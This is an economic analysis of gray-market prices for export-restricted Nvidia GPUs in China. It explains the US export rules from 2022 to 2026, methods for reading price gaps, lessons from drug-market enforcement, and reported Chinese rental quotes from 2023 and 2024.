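# Gray-market rental prices for restricted GPUs as a measure of how well export controls work

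## The chips, the rental market and the rules that restrict them

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which GPUs do far more efficiently than ordinary processors, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* The American company Nvidia dominates the GPU market. Since October 2022 the US government has required a license to sell the most advanced GPUs to China, and for most of that time its default has been to deny applications.

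A restricted GPU is an AI chip that US rules bar from sale to China or another listed country without a license. Chinese companies use these chips anyway. The gray market is the trade in them outside the maker's authorized channels. It includes goods exported in breach of US law, though sellers inside China often offer them openly, for sale or for rent. Some prices are therefore visible and can be compared with the benchmark price, which is the price of the same chip or server in an unrestricted market, usually the United States. The percentage difference is the premium. Whether a large premium shows that the controls work, or a small one shows that they leak, depends on which chip is for rent, on what terms, and how it reached China.

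### Chips and servers

The usual unit in this market is the eight-GPU server, in which fast links join the GPUs so that they can share a job. Hardly anyone deals in single chips. Nvidia's specification for the DGX B300, a server built on its B300 chip, lists eight GPUs with 2.1 terabytes of memory between them, Intel processors to run the machine, eight ports for connecting it to other servers, and internal storage. Nvidia also supplies the eight-GPU board on its own, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro build their own servers around it. A price "per server" therefore covers eight chips and a fair amount of other equipment, which varies from server to server.

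Three figures largely determine how the chips rank: how fast a chip calculates, how much memory it has, and how quickly it can read that memory (its bandwidth). Training a model depends heavily on calculation speed. Inference, or running a finished model to answer users, often depends more on bandwidth, as SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* points out. The figures below come from *GPU Network Constants*, a personal reference page by niyunsheng.

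| Chip | Generation | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere (2020) | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | Hopper (2022) | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | Hopper | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | Blackwell (2024) | 2,250 | 180 GB | 7.7 TB/s |
| B300 | Blackwell | 2,250 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

(Nvidia's own total for the DGX B300 works out at a little over 260 GB per chip.)

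The H100 and H200 calculate at the same speed because they contain the same logic die, but the H200 has more and better memory. The B300 has a similar memory advantage over the B200, and it is also faster at the low-precision 4-bit arithmetic that some inference uses. NVIDIA rates an eight-chip B300 board at 108 quadrillion of these operations per second, compared with 72 quadrillion for the B200 board.

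The H20 is hard to place in this order. Nvidia designed it for China by cutting down a Hopper chip to meet the 2023 US limits. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. But the 2023 limits restricted processing power and not bandwidth, and SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* estimated that the H20 was more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference with large language models. The H20 is by far the worst Hopper chip for training but can beat the H100, which China may not buy, at inference, so its rental price depends heavily on what the customer wants to run.

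### How sellers quote a rent

American cloud companies usually advertise a price per GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. Chinese sellers often quote a whole server by the month, in yuan. Converting between the two is simple arithmetic. Take a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, a round number for illustration only. Eight chips make it $16 per server-hour. An average month has 730 hours, so the server costs $11,680 a month, or about 82,000 yuan at an exchange rate of 7 yuan to the dollar. Over a year it comes to about $140,000. To go the other way, divide by the exchange rate, then by 730, then by 8. (Some sellers count a month as 30 days, or 720 hours, which shifts the result by a bit over 1 percent.)

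Contract terms matter more than units when comparing rental prices. A customer who rents on demand pays only for the hours used and can leave at any time. A customer who rents a server for a month also pays for idle hours, so if the machine is busy 60 percent of the time, $2 per hour rented becomes $3.33 per hour of useful work. Owners normally charge less per hour for commitments of a year or longer, which protect them if rents fall. Comparing a one-year contract in Shanghai with an on-demand price in Virginia will therefore understate the Shanghai premium, and could show a discount where none exists.

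### The rules, 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. It issued the first on October 7, 2022, as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting public comments. The rule required exporters to get a license to send advanced computing chips to anyone in China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a slightly modified H100 that the rule did not cover. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, Chinese buyers could get the H800 legally for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it.

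The block came in October 2023, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the package took effect on November 17, kept the China-wide license requirement and tightened the controls to close loopholes. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the H200, that is 989 times 16, or about 15,800. The Institute for Progress calculates that the H100 and H200 both exceed the control threshold almost tenfold. The H20 fell below the threshold, and Nvidia sold it in China without a license until April 2025, when the US government began to require one. Nvidia stopped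 shipping the chip, and the government later approved limited exports.

In December 2025, however, President Trump announced that he would permit sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the one his administration had stopped that spring. On January 15, 2026, BIS issued a rule that replaced its presumption of denial with a case-by-case review (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. The Chinese recipient must check who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. The US government also takes a 25 percent cut (Loveless, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*).

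The number of chips the rule would let through is disputed. The Institute for Progress estimated that it could permit up to a million, about four times what China could make in 2026 after adjusting for computing power. In *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*, Tom's Hardware expected the conditions to make large-scale exports difficult and noted that the Chinese government must also allow the purchases. The million is best treated as an upper limit. The effect on chip quality is easier to measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the rule cuts the performance gap created by the controls from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

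All of these rules applied to the physical chip, so none of them stopped a Chinese company from renting a restricted GPU that stayed in another country, an arrangement known as offshore rental. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rules on owning chips abroad were less clear. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sales to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company need a license wherever the subsidiary is, and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a loophole. In August, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that scored close to the best American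 ones, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese firms used Nvidia chips remotely. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, called this an unusual list for enforcement staff to compile because the activity was legal.

The remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), changed that when it took effect on November 19, 2026. It affects the supply of computing power abroad in two ways.

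First, it requires a license for advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data center outside the United States that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. At the H200's TPP of 15,840, given in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, that is about 758 chips, or 95 eight-GPU servers. About 42 servers with B200s, at some 36,000 TPP per chip on Nvidia's figures, would reach it, as would fewer than 30 servers with B300s. A Chinese start-up that rents a handful of machines stays well below the threshold, unlike a laboratory training a large model. Operators cannot avoid the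 threshold by spreading a customer over several sites, because data centers that share their workload through a network count together. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

A data center that was already serving Chinese customers above the threshold has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license. If it continues without one, it risks future export restrictions. Offshore rents from the last weeks of 2026 therefore reflect a transition period in which some operators are waiting for a license decision and others may be looking for new tenants.

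Second, exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries unusually high. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed, which is monthly according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Malaysian company is not exempt, even if it has no Chinese customers. Price comparisons can therefore no longer use Malaysia and Singapore as examples of an unrestricted market.

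### Four routes to the same computing power

A Chinese company that wants this kind of computing power can get it in four ways, and the legal position differs for each.

A Chinese AI company can use chips that it, or a Chinese cloud company, bought before a ban. These include the A100s imported before October 2022, the H800s of 2023 and the H20s sold up to April 2025. It can buy chips under license, which since January 2026 mainly means the H200. It can buy or rent diverted chips, which reached China without the license that US law requires, typically through a third country. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by electrical power. It can also rent chips offshore, particularly in Malaysia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Malaysia's giant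 data centers to be a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

Screening, also called know-your-customer or KYC, means the checks that a cloud provider or chip seller makes on who a customer is and who owns it. It works best for offshore rental, where the provider signs a contract with the customer and can cut off access at any time. The remote access rule relies on this, requiring data centers and chip exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. Screening also applies to licensed chips, through the duty to check remote users. It can realistically stop diverted chips only at the sale outside China, when the maker or distributor decides whether to believe the buyer. After that, a company in Shenzhen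 renting out a smuggled server has no reason to check whether its customers comply with American rules. Screening can't affect chips that were in China before a ban.

The routes do not supply every chip equally, so some prices are much easier to interpret than others. An A100 for rent in Beijing may have arrived legally in 2021. An H200 could have come with or without a license; Stanciuc notes that Trump cleared for export the same model that his officials say smugglers are moving. Prices for the B200 and B300 are the easiest to interpret because in 2025 Trump ruled out selling Blackwell chips to China. A B300 server in a Chinese data center therefore got there by diversion, and no legal imports affect its price.

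For the other routes, if export controls raise the cost of computing power for Chinese companies, the increase could appear at almost any point in the supply chain. The 25 percent cut applies to the purchase of a licensed H200. A data center in Johor that has to hire lawyers and trace its customers' shareholders may raise its hourly rate to cover the expense, or it may turn Chinese customers away, in which case its prices may not change. The owner of an old A100 has no new costs but can charge more if its customers have no alternative.

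## What a price gap can and cannot measure

A tariff has a published rate, but a quota or a licensing requirement does not. Trade economists usually estimate the size of such a barrier by comparing the price of a good behind it with the price elsewhere, then calculating what tariff would have produced the same gap. The premium on a restricted GPU is a price gap of this kind. It measures some of the costs of export controls fairly well but does not measure others at all.

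### The price-gap method

The method rests on the law of one price: if traders can move a good freely between two places, its price should differ by no more than the cost of moving it. Suppose an eight-GPU server sells for $550,000 in Texas and $700,000 in Shenzhen, and shipping costs $10,000. Traders could make $140,000 on each server by buying in Texas and selling in Shenzhen, and their trades would push the two prices together until the gap was about $10,000. If the gap stays at $150,000, something is stopping the trade.

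Ferrantino (2006), in *Quantifying the Trade and Economic Effects of Non-Tariff Measures*, calls the case-by-case version of this the "handicraft" method, as opposed to statistical estimates that cover many products and countries at once. The analyst follows a product from the factory to the final buyer and subtracts the freight, insurance, taxes and ordinary profit margins added along the way. The remainder is the estimated effect of the barrier. In the example, that is $140,000 on a landed price of $560,000, equivalent to a 25 percent tariff. One study that Ferrantino describes applied this method to Syria's merchandise trade in 1999 and found that non-tariff barriers cost Syrian buyers 6 percent of GDP in higher import prices, compared with 2 percent for tariffs.

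Ferrantino points out that an unusually high price does not by itself identify the policy responsible. This matters a lot for GPUs because Washington restricts sales and Beijing also has to allow purchases of the chips Washington licenses. A price gap combines the effects of both governments' policies.

The other difficulty is the benchmark price. Ideally, one would compare the Chinese price with the price without controls, but nobody can observe that, so the American price has to serve as the benchmark. If the controls keep Chinese buyers out of the American market, they probably make chips somewhat cheaper for Americans. The gap then overstates how much more Chinese companies pay because of the controls.

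### The parts of a premium

For a server sold in China, the premium breaks down roughly like this:

**Premium = tax and freight + intermediaries' margins + risk compensation + scarcity rent − discount for missing warranty and support**

Part of the price gap is risk compensation, which pays intermediaries for the chance of seizure, loss or prosecution. Another part is scarcity rent, which exists because supply cannot expand to meet demand at the current price. These are the two parts that bear on export controls, and they are the hardest to observe.

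Tax is the easiest part of a price gap to account for. According to *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), ordinary goods imported into mainland China carry 13 percent value-added tax (VAT). The magazine saw a September 2026 contract for a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan including tax, of which about 1.2 million would be VAT. Whether to subtract it depends on the buyer. A company registered for VAT can normally offset the VAT it pays against the VAT it charges customers, so the tax raises the quoted price but adds little to a cloud provider's costs.

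Brokers' fees look small. One broker whom 财经杂志 followed hoped to earn about $5,000 per server, less than 1 percent of the roughly $550,000 that the magazine gives as the US factory price. He spent nearly two months in Shenzhen without closing a deal. People who had run restaurants, sold gold or mined bitcoin were crowding into the same business, and most had no server to sell. Brokers who offer only an introduction are easy to replace, so they earn little, and the large profits go to whoever controls the servers.

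The discount for missing support works in the opposite direction and makes the measured premium too low. A gray-market server may lack a valid warranty, access to the maker's technicians or a reliable supply of spare parts, which would make it worse than the benchmark server. If a buyer values that support at $50,000, the benchmark price should be reduced by that amount, to $500,000, before the comparison. Ferrantino describes the same problem for ordinary imports, where analysts often have to assume that two goods are identical when they are not.

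### Risk compensation and scarcity rent

Suppose that smugglers can buy as many servers as they like for $550,000 and lose one in five on the way. To deliver four they must buy five, at a cost of $2.75 million. They break even at $687,500 per delivered server, a premium of 25 percent. In general the break-even price is the purchase price divided by the share that arrives, and the premium rises faster than the losses:

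| Share of servers lost | Bought per server delivered | Break-even price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | $579,000 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.11 | $611,000 | 11% |
| 20% | 1.25 | $687,500 | 25% |
| One third | 1.5 | $825,000 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | $1,100,000 | 100% |
| 75% | 4 | $2,200,000 | 300% |

These figures don't include compensation for the risk of prison. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) gives a simple way to add it. If a dealer has a 50 percent chance of a prison term that he would want $500,000 to serve, he needs an extra $250,000 to make the business worthwhile. That adds only $2,500 per server if he sells 100 servers, but $125,000 per server if he sells two. Risk compensation should therefore be a much smaller part of the price for an organization that sells servers by the hundred than for someone who sells one or two.

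(This assumes that people know the risks they are taking. 财经杂志 interviewed a man who helped transport two B300 servers and expected to earn about 10,000 yuan on each. He found out later that the pair was worth more than 10 million yuan in Shenzhen.)

Suppose instead that only 1,000 servers a month can reach China at any price. Buyers bid against each other until 1,000 are left, so the price depends on what the 1,000th buyer will pay rather than on the costs of smuggling. If that is $700,000, smugglers who lose one server in five make a small profit. If demand grows and the 1,000th buyer will pay $1.5 million, the premium rises to 173 percent. The break-even price is still $687,500, and the other $812,500 is scarcity rent.

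If tougher enforcement raises losses from one in five to one in three, the price rises from $687,500 to $825,000 when supply is unlimited. When supply is fixed and the price is $1.5 million, the same increase in losses cuts the smugglers' profit, but the price rises only if fewer than 1,000 servers arrive.

A single price cannot show whether a gap comes from seizure risk or from demand exceeding supply, but price changes can help. 财经杂志 reports that Shenzhen quotes for a B300 server rose from 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April 2026 to more than 17 million in October. If seizure losses alone explained these prices, smugglers would have been losing between a third and a half of their servers in April and almost four in five by October. That is hard to believe. It is much more likely that most of the increase came from demand growing faster than supply, although risk may also have risen.

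Scarcity can also increase the risk that sellers default. Many buyers pay in advance for a server due in a month or more, and the seller can break the contract if prices rise before delivery. One broker gave 财经杂志 the example of a server sold in advance for 7 million yuan that has a market price of 13 million when it arrives. The seller can pay the first buyer a 30 percent penalty, or 2.1 million, sell to someone else and still make 3.9 million more than by honoring the contract. A buyer who understands this will pay more for a server that is already in Shenzhen. Some of the premium on servers available immediately therefore pays for protection against default and has little to do with customs enforcement.

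### What drug markets suggest about enforcement

*Risks and Prices*, a 1986 essay by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman on cocaine, heroin and marijuana, developed the standard model of how enforcement affects the prices of illegal goods. In the model, enforcement acts like a tax. If police seize a third of all drugs, dealers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that customers use, and they pass on the cost. They also charge for the risk of prison and violence, much as a deep-sea diver earns more than a construction worker.

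Smuggling can raise prices many times over. Caulkins and Reuter put the price of a kilogram of cocaine at less than $1,500 when it left Colombia and around $15,000 when it reached Miami, while a courier company would carry a legal kilogram over a similar distance for under $50. They attribute almost all of the difference to risk, because smugglers compete with each other and so cannot charge monopoly prices. If a tenfold markup is possible without any scarcity rent, a large GPU premium alone does not prove a shortage.

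But the model does not easily explain later cocaine prices. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a cocaine seller's risk of going to prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price, adjusted for inflation and purity, was only a quarter as high. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) conclude that prohibition itself raises prices far above legal levels, but they found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further, and the few studies they found all had serious problems. In an earlier analysis, described in *The effect of variation in high-level domestic drug enforcement*, DiNardo found no significant relationship between cocaine seizures and prices.

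Prices sometimes jump after a crackdown. The American cocaine shortage of 1989–90 raised prices by 50 to 100 percent at its peak and lasted about 18 months. In Australia, the price of heroin tripled in 2001 and was still double its old level in 2003. These cases are exceptions, and a review by the Global Initiative (2025), which studies organized crime, found no case in which an enforcement shock demonstrably had a lasting effect on drug markets.

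Caulkins and Reuter argue that drug seizures do little because dealers can replace what they lose at wholesale cost. A seizure of about 100 kilograms of heroin in Vancouver in September 2000 had no detectable effect on the local market over the next 30 days. Removing something that many suppliers rely on seems to work better, at least for a while. The price of methamphetamine in the United States rose 59 percent between 1994 and 1995 and 44 percent between 1997 and 1998. Researchers link both increases to controls on the chemicals used to make it.

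How much of this applies to GPUs? There are good reasons to expect enforcement to have a larger effect on servers than on cocaine:

- Growing and refining cocaine accounts for less than 1 percent of its retail price, so a lost shipment costs little to replace near the source. A smuggler who loses a server loses $550,000.
- Replacements may be slow to arrive. New orders for B300s took 26 to 40 weeks in November 2026, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report that Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, relays.
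- Caulkins and Reuter suspect that enforcement works better in young markets, where demand can outgrow the number of people able to supply it, though they admit that there is hardly any direct evidence for this. The B300 market is certainly young.

*A budding science of illegal markets* (Caulkins, 2026) compares nine kinds of illegal market and finds that organizations operating in defiance of a government rarely use expensive fixed equipment, because the authorities can easily find and seize it. A data center full of smuggled servers is expensive and fixed, but companies can run one in China because the government that bans the trade is in the United States. Most of the risk of seizure ends when the server arrives, before the rental stage, so most of the compensation for that risk should already be in the purchase price. In the American cocaine trade of 1990, by contrast, compensation for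 the risk of prison and violence made up more than half of the retail price.

### From a server price to an hourly rent

The cost of a smuggled server reaches rental customers through its owner, who has to earn back the purchase price. According to the encyclopedia entry *user cost*, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson derived the standard formula in 1967 by assuming that the price of an asset equals the present value of the rent it will earn, after taxes and depreciation, and solving for the rent. A simplified version for an eight-GPU server, leaving out taxes, is:

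**Implied rent per GPU-hour = (P × (i + d) + C) ÷ (8 × 8,760 × u)**

*P* is the price of the server, *i* is the yearly interest rate, *d* is the share of its value that the server loses in a year, and *C* is the yearly cost of electricity, space, repairs and staff. Utilization, *u*, is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that customers pay for. A server rented by the month counts as fully utilized even if the customer leaves it idle. People often forget the interest. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009) calls it a misconception that depreciation covers the full cost of using an asset.

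Take a $500,000 server that loses 25 percent of its value a year, with interest at 10 percent, running costs of $50,000 and 80 percent utilization. The yearly cost is $50,000 in interest, $125,000 in depreciation and $50,000 in running costs, or $225,000 altogether. Customers pay for 56,064 GPU-hours, so the implied rent is $4.01. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Yearly cost | Implied rent |
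|---|---|---|
| None | $225,000 | $4.01 |
| Server costs $1 million | $400,000 | $7.13 |
| Server costs $1.5 million | $575,000 | $10.26 |
| Utilization is 50% | $225,000 | $6.42 |
| Server loses 50% of its value in a year | $350,000 | $6.24 |
| Server gains 10% in value in a year | $50,000 | $0.89 |

Tripling the price of the server raises the implied rent by 156 percent, not 200 percent, because running costs stay the same. A rental premium should therefore be somewhat smaller than the purchase premium, even if the owner passes the full increase on to renters.

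The effect is still far stronger than in the heroin trade, where economists disagree about how much import prices matter. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of heroin that costs $50,000 per kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street. A 50 percent rise in the border price would raise the street price by 5 percent if dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, but by as much as 50 percent if their other costs grow in proportion to the drug's value. For servers, the two assumptions give closer results, because the purchase price accounts for 78 percent of the yearly cost in the first row of the table.

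The table also shows that an implied rent depends heavily on utilization and depreciation, which are mostly guesses. A reasonable change in either can move the result by more than 50 percent. If the implied rent is $6 in China and the actual rent is $4 in the United States, the gap could reflect a real premium or just a Chinese owner who struggles to find customers.

### Why rents and purchase prices can diverge

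In the last row of the table, the owner expects the server to be worth more in a year. The gain in value covers the interest, so a rent of 89 cents is enough to break even. B300 servers in Shenzhen rose in value by much more than 10 percent in 2026, although hardly anyone expects computers to appreciate. An owner who expects prices to keep rising can accept a low rent or not rent the server out at all.

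The rent depends on how many people in China want a GPU this month and how many are available. According to the OECD manual, the purchase price equals the discounted benefits the buyer expects from the server over its whole life, so it also reflects any shortage the buyer expects later.

Some simple arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a server lasts four years and earns $150,000 a year after running costs in a normal market, or $450,000 a year during a shortage. Ignoring interest:

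- With no shortage, the server is worth $600,000.
- If a shortage lasts all four years, it is worth $1.8 million, a premium of 200 percent.
- If the shortage ends after two years, it is worth $1.2 million, a premium of 100 percent. The rent today is the same as in the four-year shortage.
- If the shortage starts a year from now, the server is already worth $1.5 million, although today's rent shows no premium at all.

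News about future policy should therefore move purchase prices more than rents. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that President Trump has said the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China within two to three years, once a newer generation is out. Someone buying a B300 server who believes this should pay for no more than two or three years of scarcity, while someone renting a server for a month has little reason to change what they pay.

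Rents are the better measure of how scarce computing power is now, while purchase prices better reflect how scarce buyers think it will be, and buyers can be wrong. Anyone who uses a normal rate of depreciation to convert a purchase price into an implied rent is assuming that buyers aren't speculating.

### Why offshore rental caps Chinese rents

If a Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia for $7 an hour, and the inconvenience of working from a distance costs it another 50 cents, it has no reason to pay more than $7.50 in Shanghai. Offshore rental therefore puts a ceiling on rents inside China:

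**Rent in China ≤ offshore rent + extra cost of working offshore**

The ceiling holds no matter how much the server cost. If a smuggled server costs $1.5 million, for an implied rent of $10.26, and the ceiling is $7.50, the owner loses money on every hour and cannot raise the price without losing the customer. Investors would normally stop buying servers to rent out. The remaining buyers would be companies that can't use a foreign data center, perhaps because their data must stay in China, and people who expect the ceiling to disappear. We would expect a low rental premium alongside a high purchase premium in this situation, so the low rent would not be evidence that smuggling is easy.

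The ceiling holds only if Chinese customers can rent GPUs offshore, and in late 2026 that became less certain. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. After the remote access rule took effect, some sellers refused to supply any cloud company that rented capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A start-up that needs a few servers may still find them abroad more easily than a large laboratory can, and the ceiling would then depend on the customer's size.

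Closing the offshore route also affects the American benchmark price. Asian data centers that had been serving Chinese companies began offering their spare capacity to Americans, and B300 rents fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up. 方 reports that B300 rents inside China rose by nearly 10 percent from the middle of November. If the two figures are comparable, the ratio of Chinese to American rents rose by about 18 percent, and the fall in American rents accounted for more than two fifths of that increase. The index had been $4.55 a year earlier, so it moved much more over the year than in the month of the new rule. Comparing a Chinese quote from one month with an American quote from another can therefore easily produce a premium that never existed.

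### What a premium of zero can mean

A premium of zero can occur either when smugglers easily evade the controls or when no chips are getting through. In the first case, smuggling is cheap and safe, so arbitrage brings the price in China down to the US price plus freight and tax.

Weak demand can also keep the price gap small. Ferrantino explains that an import quota creates a price gap only when importers use all or nearly all of it. Otherwise, the quota doesn't restrict imports, and the gap should be zero. The limit on H200 exports to China, half the volume shipped to US customers, is a quota of this type. If Chinese companies never want that many, the limit will have no effect on the price, though the US government's 25 percent cut still will. Demand can also fall because customers find a substitute. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have started moving their 2027 hardware budgets toward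 Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. If those chips turn out to be good enough, the premium on Nvidia's could shrink even if no additional servers enter the country.

An old stock of chips can have the same effect. The owner of an A100 imported before October 2022 has already paid for it and gains by renting it out at any price above its running cost. If enough customers move to newer chips, A100 rents in China can fall to the American level or below, even if smuggling stops completely. The premium can also stay negative, as it did for some Chinese rents in 2024, because American companies are unlikely to send their data to a server in Shenzhen to save 50 cents an hour, so arbitrage does little to close the gap.

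Enforcement can reduce trade without changing the price. If it worries both buyers and sellers, sellers ask for more and buyers offer less, and the two effects may cancel out. *The relative effectiveness of law enforcement policies aimed at reducing illegal trade* tested several kinds of seizure in laboratory markets where participants traded for money. Under "product seizure", the average price rose about 6 percent and the number of units traded fell by 15 percent. Under "trade seizure", the number of units traded fell by 32 percent, but the price did not differ significantly from its level without enforcement. *How Much Do Non-Tariff Measures Cost?*, a survey of trade economists' methods, lists quantity gaps alongside price gaps as a way to estimate the size of a barrier, but measuring a quantity gap for restricted GPUs requires knowing how many chips got through.

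## Rental prices quoted inside China, 2023 to 2026

The direct evidence on GPU rental prices in China is a handful of quotes that journalists got from cloud companies, brokers and customers. The quotes cover four chips over roughly three years, and few include full contract terms. The conversions below use the approximate exchange rate at the time, which was 7.1 to 7.25 yuan to the dollar up to early 2025 and 6.7 to 7 in 2026.

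### The shortage of 2023 and early 2024

The earliest figure comes from the market's peak, when an eight-GPU H100 server rented for about 180,000 yuan a month, according to TechSpot, citing a March 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review. That is about $4.28 per GPU-hour. The peak probably came in late 2023 or early 2024. MIT Technology Review (2025) reported that traders were bragging at that time about the shipments they had secured, and that a single H100 could sell for 200,000 yuan ($28,000).

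Whether $4.28 was expensive by American standards depends on the length of the lease. SemiAnalysis put one-year H100 contracts at $2.65 to $3.30 in the second half of 2023, which would make the Chinese price 30 to 60 percent higher. Customers who needed a chip at short notice paid far more. Willison (2024) summarizes an analysis by Eugene Cheah, founder of the model-hosting company Featherless, who put H100 rents during the shortage at $8 an hour, almost double the Chinese price. The Chinese price was for a monthly lease, which is closer to a one-year contract than to an on-demand rental, so a premium seems more likely than a discount.

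Chinese authorities evidently thought that computing power was too expensive for small companies. In early 2024 they were offering computing vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000 to start-ups that trained language models, according to TechPowerUp, which cites the Financial Times. At the peak rent, a voucher would have paid for one H100 server for 5.5 to 11 months. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which reportedly held most of the country's Nvidia hardware, had become less willing to rent it out because they needed it themselves.

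### September 2024: cheaper than in the United States

Within months the shortage seemed to be over. In *Nvidia's AI chips are cheaper to rent in China than US* (2024), Ryan McMorrow and Eleanor Olcott of the Financial Times reported that four small Chinese cloud companies were charging local tech groups roughly $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s in a basic configuration. Small American clouds charged about $10 for the same setup. Per GPU-hour, that is $0.75 in China and $1.25 in the US, so the Chinese price was 40 percent lower. It works out to about 31,000 yuan per server per month.

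People in the AI and cloud industries told the newspaper that the low prices suggested Nvidia chips were plentiful in China and the US controls were being evaded. McMorrow and Olcott also concluded that the chips were reaching China easily.

The large Chinese clouds charged much more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* gives the details. Alibaba and ByteDance listed similar servers at two to four times the small companies' rates, then offered discounts that made them comparable to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which charged $15 to $32 an hour. Two to four times $6 is $12 to $24. The size of the premium, and even its sign, therefore depends on which companies one compares:

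| Price per server-hour | Against small US clouds ($10) | Against AWS ($15–32) |
|---|---|---|
| Small Chinese clouds ($6) | −40% | −60% to −81% |
| Large Chinese clouds, list price ($12–24) | +20% to +140% | −20% to −25% |

(The bottom right cell compares the low ends of the two ranges with each other, and likewise the high ends.)

TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024) relays one explanation from the Financial Times' sources for why the large clouds cost so much more. Large companies have to consider compliance and are reluctant to use smuggled chips, which puts them at a disadvantage against small companies that worry less. The large clouds themselves emphasize stability and security.

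At most part of the difference reflects a premium for legally obtained chips. AWS also charged 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as small American clouds, for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Large clouds charge more everywhere for reliability, support and the other services that come with the server. The ratio in China was only a quarter to a third higher than in the United States, and compliance can explain at most that excess. Even this limit is too high, because it ignores the discounts.

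### What could explain the discount

The same reporting contains good evidence that smuggling had not made the chips cheap, which would have been the simplest explanation for the $6 rent. Sellers on the shopping platforms Taobao and Xiaohongshu offered A100s at slight markups over foreign prices, and traders in Shenzhen wanted $23,000 to $30,000 for an H100, compared with the $20,000 to $23,000 that Tom's Hardware gives as Nvidia's official price. Easy smuggling can explain why there was no large premium, but if an A100 cost slightly more to buy in China and 40 percent less to rent, the cost of the chip can't be the reason for the low rent.

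Cheaper electricity in China doesn't save enough to explain the price gap of $4 an hour. An eight-A100 server draws at most about 6.5 kilowatts. If power costs 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 9 cents in China, the Chinese owner saves 23 cents an hour. Even free electricity would save only 81 cents an hour, or perhaps $1.20 with a generous allowance for cooling.

Subsidies could explain more, but not the vouchers, which increase what customers can pay and so, if anything, push rents up. Support for data centers pushes rents down. Some operators built data centers to get subsidized electricity or state-backed loans and never meant to use them for AI, according to EMARKETER's summary of the MIT Technology Review investigation. An owner who has already profited from the loan can afford to rent out the servers for very little.

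Old stock probably mattered too, because the owner of an A100 imported before the ban gains from any rent above the running cost. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI computing before the controls, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia could still sell the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links between chips, there for a year after the ban.

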